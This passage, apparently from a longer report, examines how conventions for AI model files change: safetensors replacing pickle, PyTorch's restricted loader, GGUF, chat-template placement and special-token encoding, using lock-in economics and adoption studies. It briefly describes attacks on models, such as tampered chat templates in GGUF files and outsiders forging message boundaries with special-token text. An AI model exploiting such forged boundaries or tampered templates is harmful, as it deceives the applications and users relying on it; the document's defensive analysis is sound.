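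Safetensors isn't a formal standard either. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), Matt White, the foundation's chief technology officer for AI, calls it "a de facto standard". That's accurate, because moving a project to a foundation doesn't put its specification through the consensus and appeals process that OMB describes.

A foundation's project can go on to become a formal standard. SPDX, a format for listing software components, is a Linux Foundation project, and ISO adopted a version of it in 2021, before it had fields for AI models. CycloneDX, a rival format, already had such fields when the standards organisation Ecma International adopted it in 2024. Neither announcement about safetensors mentions a plan to seek formal standardisation.

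The specification for signing models comes from OpenSSF, which also belongs to the Linux Foundation. Some publishers follow it, but Qwen3.5-4B's repository has neither a signature nor a list of components in either format.

No formal body seems to have adopted a standard for chat templates, role names or special tokens. Runtime developers instead copy OpenAI's request format and leave each model's developer to decide how to convert the messages into text.

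### Leaving the choice to adoption

One view is that people will choose good conventions if left alone. Those who use a format every day notice its faults sooner than a committee would, and they can abandon a bad one without asking permission. Safetensors spread as a replacement for pickle because it was safer, simpler and faster to load, not because an authority required it.

Hugging Face, which owns the model hub, did a lot to help safetensors spread. It helped pay for an audit of the format, made it a default, and ran a bot that proposed converted files to other people's repositories.

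Special tokens are a harder case for this view, because the more widely adopted choice was the less safe one. Qwen's developers knowingly gave up a safer way of handling text that imitates these tokens because other people's tools worked differently.

This is probably because developers notice incompatibility at once, when a tool gives an unexpected result, but may never notice that outsiders can forge a message boundary. A forged boundary may also harm an application's users, who had no part in choosing the tokenizer. Developers can be expected to choose formats and tools for speed and convenience, and they will adopt more secure ones when these also offer those benefits, as safetensors did.

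### Whether a neutral foundation is enough

Supporters of foundations worry mostly about control by one company. Competitors are more willing to improve a shared format if none of them owns it, and the format can survive the sale of the company that created it. The timing of the safetensors transfer supports their argument, since Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face less than five months later.

For safetensors, the foundation solves the ownership problem fairly well but does much less about unsafe downloads. Someone who downloaded a pickle file from the hub on 9 April got the same file, with the same warnings, as they would have on 7 April.

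The foundation could, for instance, add the version number that Trail of Bits recommended in its audit. It couldn't make every runtime read the new version or any hub reject the old one. But it hosts both PyTorch and vLLM, so it is a good place to negotiate shared defaults. That might achieve more than a new specification, if the maintainers of those projects agreed.

### Enforcement by a hub

Voluntary precautions mainly protect careful people, and attackers can target the others. A hub's staff can see every upload and change, and can block a file for everyone. Both points are strong arguments for making someone responsible for enforcement.

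Tampered chat templates show why it matters who decides. Within days, Hugging Face disabled the five repositories that Düzgün had reported, which neither a foundation nor the llama.cpp project could have done. Hugging Face could go further and hold back any GGUF file with an unfamiliar template until someone has reviewed it.

But an outside researcher found those five repositories, so Hugging Face may not have been checking for violations, even though it had the power to enforce its rules. Its decisions also apply only to its own site, and a copy of one malicious file remained available on Ollama's hub.

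The same power worries the Justice Department. A company that can hold back a dangerous file can also hold back a competitor's model, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it has done. Hugging Face gave no explanation when it removed one version of GLM-5.3 and left a similar one online.

Rules that anyone can check would limit this problem. For example, a hub could refuse GGUF files that contain unexplained data after the last tensor. If the hub refused a file by mistake, the publisher could repeat the calculation and prove it. A rule against "suspicious" templates would catch more attacks but leave much more to the judgement of the hub's owner.

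### Requirements from public bodies

Many people whom an unsafe model could harm have no say in these conventions. The victim of a phishing email didn't choose the model used to write it and can't complain to the maintainers of a file format. A government can represent those people, impose the same duties on every hub in its territory, and give publishers a right of appeal.

Model cards are a promising area for legal requirements, because voluntary practice has produced many cards but little evidence about safety. A law could require publishers to report the results of a named test run on the exact files they distribute. Current laws mostly don't cover small open models or the people who adapt them.

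Extending the duty to everyone would be difficult. Huang counts more than three million models on Hugging Face, and many of their publishers are hobbyists or live in other countries. Some would stop publishing, and others would copy a safety statement from the parent model. Regulating the hubs would be more practical. A government could require a hub to show whether a publisher has reported testing the current version, without making the hub vouch for the result.

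Governments also have aims other than making model files safe. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia warned investors in its filing about possible restrictions on open-source AI and on models from China. Removing the Chinese Qwen models from Hugging Face wouldn't make loaders safer, and it would probably send the models' users to other hubs.

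Public purchasing is a more modest option that needs no new formal standard. OMB's rules already allow a US agency to ask suppliers for weights in safetensors, a signature covering both the template and the weights, and test results for the version it receives. This would give large developers a reason to produce all three, though it wouldn't bind hobbyists.

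## What it takes to change a convention

Whoever decides on a safer convention still has to deal with the files and programs that follow the old one. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022, but pickle files are still common on its hub four years later. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether people can get stuck with a poor standard even when a better one exists. Their arguments help explain why some model file conventions changed quickly and others have hardly changed.

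### The argument for lock-in

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to the years around 1870, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine so that its metal typebars jammed less often. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines soon avoided the jamming in other ways, and some had more sensible layouts. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

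David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was taught on QWERTY machines. Touch typing gave the typing business three features that together locked the layout in, and all three have counterparts in model files.

| Feature | Typewriters | Model files |
|---|---|---|
| Technical interrelatedness | A keyboard needs typists who know its layout | A weights file needs programs that can read it |
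| Economies of scale | The more offices had QWERTY machines, the more it paid to learn QWERTY | The more files use a format, the more it pays to write software for it |
| Investment that is hard to reverse | Retraining typists was expensive | Somebody has to convert the old files and check the results |

Each person who chose QWERTY made the next person more likely to choose it, so small early accidents could decide which keyboard layout became standard.

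Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled this kind of competition. In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second user, and so on. After a hundred adoptions, A is worth 20. B would have been worth 34 with as many adoptions, but nobody had a reason to start using it.

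A new standard usually has to compete with one that people already use. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) shows that if the change has to be gradual, the first people to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. This can produce "excess inertia", where a worthwhile change doesn't happen. It also describes the opposite problem, "excess momentum", where a new standard spreads too easily and strands the people who depend on the old one.

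### A toy example

Suppose a safe file format is worth 1 more to each user than an old, unsafe one, and compatibility is worth 10 times the share of other users with the same format. If a share *x* of the others use the safe format, then the safe format is worth 1 + 10*x* to a user and the old one is worth 10(1 − *x*).

| Others using the safe format | Value of the safe format | Value of the old format |
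|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 30% | 4 | 7 |
| 45% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 7 | 4 |
| 100% | 11 | 0 |

A user switches only once more than 45% of users have switched. If everyone switched together, each user's payoff would rise from 10 to 11, but the payoff for the first user to switch alone falls from 10 to 1.

Improving the safe format doesn't help much. If its advantage is *b* instead of 1, the threshold is (10 − *b*)/20, so doubling the advantage lowers the threshold only from 45% to 40%. Making everyone's tools read both formats works much better. Compatibility is then worth 10 whichever format the user picks, so the safe format is worth 11 and the old one 10, and the user switches even if nobody else has.

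In practice, people update their tools at different times. Suppose a publisher values the formats in the same way, and a share *s* of the audience can read both formats while the rest can read only the old one. An old file reaches everyone and is worth 10. A safe file is worth 1 + 10*s*, which is more than 10 only if *s* is above 90%. The publisher can avoid this choice by offering both files, which takes only some extra storage. That makes the safe format easy to introduce, but it gives the publisher no reason to delete the unsafe file.

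### The objection

In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) agree that old choices affect later ones but doubt that markets often get stuck with something worse than they could have had. An old choice may persist and do no harm, or it may turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. They count the result as a failure only if people could have known about a better alternative and reached it at a cost lower than the benefit.

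They think Arthur's example leaves out most of what people do to avoid such failures. A company that owns technology B can pay people to start using it. On Arthur's numbers, this would cost only about 63 in total. The first user of B needs 6 to make up the difference from A, the next needs 5.7, and so on until B has twenty users and is worth as much as A was at the start. Once a hundred people use B, each is better off by 14 than they would have been with A, or 1,400 in total, and the owner can charge for some of that.

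Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that users can look ahead. If early users know that a hundred more will follow, they can see that B will serve them all better. But Arthur found that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on which technology people expect to win. In the toy example, choosing the safe format now makes sense for someone who expects 60% of others to use it, but not for someone who expects 30%.

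The historical evidence for the keyboard story is weak. David cites US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) finds "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is the inferior layout. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Dvorak himself supervised the Navy experiments, which they consider rigged. They also note that the Beta video format lost to VHS despite a two-year lead, because VHS tapes could hold a whole film.

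This is a good reason to distrust QWERTY as an example, but it doesn't settle the question for model files, because nobody disputes that pickle is less safe than safetensors. The solution Liebowitz and Margolis describe also needs someone who profits from the switch. That is plausible when the new format is faster, because users notice the speed and a company can benefit from providing it. It is less plausible when the main benefit is protection from a rare attack, particularly one that would harm somebody else. Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident about choices made outside markets, where nobody can get rich by selling the better solution.

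### How safetensors spread

Hugging Face behaved much like the owner of technology B. It helped pay for the audit and did much of the work of converting other people's files. Its conversion tool made a safetensors copy of a repository's weights and opened a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner could accept or ignore, to add it. Accepting the copy didn't break compatibility, because the old file could stay.

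*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 model repositories that were created before safetensors was released and that changed in 2024. The first safetensors files appeared in these repositories six days after the release, but a contributor to the safetensors project added them. Of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7% were accepted pull requests from the conversion tool.

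So the owners of older models mostly adopted safetensors when someone else had done the conversion. Of the repositories that adopted the format, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files, as we would expect from the toy example. The sample probably overstates how readily owners accepted conversions, because accepting one in 2024 was a change that could qualify a repository for the study.

Most of the safetensors files that people added without the tool appeared after November 2023, probably because Transformers began saving models as safetensors by default that month. From then on, someone who finetuned a model with the library and saved it got a safetensors file without having to choose the format.

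The conversion tool was much less successful across the whole hub. By the time of the study, it had proposed changes to 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9% of its pull requests and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% for requests made in 2023 to 30.6% for those made in 2024. Owners accepted 93% of the requests made by Hugging Face staff.

### What developers thought of it

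Casey and colleagues suggest that developers either didn't trust the tool or didn't want it. In the 27 pull requests where at least two people had commented, the researchers found that the main concern was whether the converted file still worked. A few developers reported files that were corrupt or wouldn't load. Another said the converted file behaved like the original model instead of the finetuned one.

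Tied weights, where two parts of a model share the same numbers, are one possible cause of such problems. Safetensors and PyTorch handle them differently. Hugging Face's developers said that the tool compared the two versions' outputs but not their internal values.

Still, 27 discussions can't explain tens of thousands of open requests. Anyone could ask the tool to convert any public model, so many requests probably went to owners who hadn't asked for a conversion and no longer looked at the repository. Accepting a request also means checking the new file, and the conversion mostly benefits the people who download it. An owner can ignore the request without having any opinion about safetensors.

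The team also analysed 418 posts and discussions from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. In most of them, people wanted to know how to load or save the files or had trouble installing the library. Many people contrasted the format with pickle and knew about the danger, but one developer wrote that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and that safetensors files loaded much faster. In the terms of the toy example, speed gave that developer a private reason to switch, regardless of any worry about attacks.

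### PyTorch changes its default

PyTorch couldn't wait for everyone to convert their files, so it also made loading pickle files safer. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* describes the first version of the restricted loader, which was off by default. An operator could set an environment variable to force its use everywhere. PyTorch released the option in version 1.13 on 28 October 2022 (PyTorch, 2022).

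The restriction became the default in version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) announced on 29 January 2025. The change took two years and three months. Kellas and colleagues date the two versions to November 2022 and November 2024, but PyTorch's announcements are the better source.

PyTorch had warned users about the change since version 2.4. In *BC-Breaking Change* (BC stands for backward compatibility), PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained what would happen and why. She gave the example of an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who had attacked model training on a large cluster by putting code into checkpoints, the files that save a model's state during training.

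The new default treated files differently depending on how their makers had saved them.

| What the file contains | What happens in version 2.6 |
|---|---|
| A dictionary of plain tensors, as PyTorch recommends | It loads as before |
| NumPy arrays, special kinds of tensor and some other objects | The user has to approve the functions or classes they need |
| A whole model object | Loading fails unless the user turns the restriction off |

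This is a sensible way to change a default. People who had followed PyTorch's advice didn't need to change anything, and the others got an error message with instructions. Library authors learned from the warnings what everyone else's copy of PyTorch would soon do, and had time to prepare. PyTorch also offered a tool, TorchFix, for finding code that relied on the old default.

The change still stopped some models from loading. The restricted loader rejects at least one file in 15.4% of popular pickle-only repositories, and those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a single month, which explains why some libraries, such as flair, turned the restriction off. Kellas and colleagues attribute such decisions to convenience and pressure from users. Users complain to a library's maintainers when a model stops loading, but have no reason to complain when one loads without protection.

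PyTorch also made it easier to avoid pickle. Version 2.13, which PyTorch (2026) announced in July 2026, lets the ordinary loading function detect safetensors files automatically and read them without a separate library. This is close to the case in the toy example where tools read both formats, though PyTorch still labels the feature's interface "unstable". The feature helps only people who have updated, and it came nearly four years after the release of safetensors.

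### New models and old ones

Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, while Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures do not show that pickle's share fell by four fifths in about a year.

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 16,661 | 10,023 |
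| Monthly downloads | At least 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Created | At any time before the count | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| How they recognised pickle | By the file's extension | By Hugging Face's scan results, or by testing the file |
| Share with pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% |

The method of recognising pickle accounts for some of the difference. Several extensions that often indicate pickle can also belong to other kinds of file. Qin and colleagues found that 580 of their 1,266 suspicious files without a usable scan result didn't need pickle. Counting by extension would have included those 580 files.

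The age of the repositories probably matters more. The March 2025 figure covers everything popular on the hub at the time, including models from before safetensors existed, while the later figure covers only new repositories. Suppose a hub has 10,000 popular repositories and 45% of them contain pickle. Over the next year it gains another 10,000, of which 9% contain pickle, and nobody deletes anything. The overall share falls to 27%, but the number of repositories with pickle rises from 4,500 to 5,400.

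The low figure for new repositories is good evidence that the convention for publishing models has changed, but it doesn't show that old pickle files have gone away. The 929 new repositories still held 9,544 pickle files between them, and their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. One of the files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Popular old models can also stay in use for years. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face were available only as pickle. Pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had many more, but those downloads are a weaker measure of the danger because a program that loads safetensors by default may never open the pickle file.

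Deleting every pickle file would break old software and make some research impossible to repeat. This would be an example of Farrell and Saloner's excess momentum, at least for files that no one has converted. The case for removing pickle files is stronger when they have a tested safetensors copy beside them, but some users may still have programs that open only the old file. Hugging Face calls safetensors its hub's default format but still supports pickle.

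### A quicker break with GGUF

llama.cpp changed its format much more abruptly. GGUF replaced the earlier one in August 2023. New versions of llama.cpp stopped loading the old files, so users had to convert them, download new ones or keep an old version of the program.

This was easier than abandoning pickle would have been, mainly because llama.cpp's maintainers controlled both the format and the main program that read it. Repackagers had also made most of the files from weights that the original developers still offered, and could make new ones from the same source. A pickle file, however, may be the only copy of a model, and many libraries have their own code for loading it.

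GGUF's named entries also make later changes less disruptive, because an older program can ignore an entry it doesn't recognize. Safety wasn't the main purpose of the change to GGUF, and the same flexibility later created a new risk by making room for the chat template, which attackers have since tampered with.

### Moving the chat template

A change can also be almost invisible to users, as when Qwen moved its chat template from the tokenizer's settings to a separate file, which is easier to read and compare across versions. Nobody has to convert older repositories as long as runtimes check both places.

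Runtimes will probably have to support both the old and new template locations for a long time, which leaves some room for mistakes. If a repository has a different template in each place, a reviewer might read one while the runtime uses the other. Moving the template also doesn't change what it can do, so reviewers still have to check its contents.

### Special tokens, in software and in weights

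Changing how special tokens work is harder, because the convention is partly in the software and partly in the weights. A runtime's developers can change the encoding for every model they support without new weights, for example by adopting nameless tokenization.

The main obstacle is compatibility with applications that send the runtime a whole conversation as a single block of text. If the runtime encoded that text as ordinary characters, the real markers would stop working too. A developer who makes this change alone breaks other people's programs for little visible benefit, like the lone user in the toy example who gets 1 instead of 10. Qwen was in that position before it gave up its tokenizer's safer default.

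Supporting both old and new formats helps less with messages than it did with weights. A program that can open safetensors as well as pickle lets people move to the safer format. A runtime that accepts both separated messages and one joined text also helps people move, but an outsider can still forge a boundary in any application that sends the joined text. Developers have to change those applications to protect them.

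A model learns the meaning of a special token during training, so a software update cannot change it. To change the meaning, a developer has to train the model further and publish new weights. Other people then have to download those weights and repeat their own finetuning.

David described a similar imbalance between typewriter makers and typists in the 1890s. Makers could switch to another keyboard cheaply, but typists couldn't easily learn another layout, so the makers adapted their machines to the typists. Runtime developers likewise adapt their software to each model's existing tokens, because that is much cheaper than retraining the model. If the tokens are poorly chosen, developers have to support them for as long as people use the model, and its finetuned descendants usually inherit them.

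The table compares these changes. For special tokens it separates the software from the weights, because different people have to act.

| Convention | Who has to act | Whether old files still work | Time taken | What remained exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights format for new models | Hugging Face, authors of saving software, publishers | Yes | Released in September 2022; 9.3% of popular repositories created in 2025–26 still had pickle | Old pickle files, including many with a safetensors copy beside them |
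| PyTorch's default for loading pickle | PyTorch, then library authors | Most do; the rest need approval or unrestricted loading | October 2022 to January 2025 | Users of libraries that turn the restriction off, and anyone with an old version |
| llama.cpp's file format | llama.cpp's maintainers, then repackagers | Not in new versions, unless someone converts them | One change in August 2023 | Chat templates inside the new files |
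| Location of the chat template | Hugging Face, model developers, makers of runtimes | Yes, if the runtime looks in both places | Between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, in Qwen's case | Whatever the template contains |
| Encoding of special tokens | Makers of tokenizers and runtimes, application developers | Yes, but some applications need changes | Unfinished; Transformers has had an optional setting since August 2023 | Models under default settings, and many tool markers even with the setting on |
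| Meaning of special tokens | Model developers, through training | Yes, with the old meaning | At least until the next version of each model | Every copy of the old weights that people still use |
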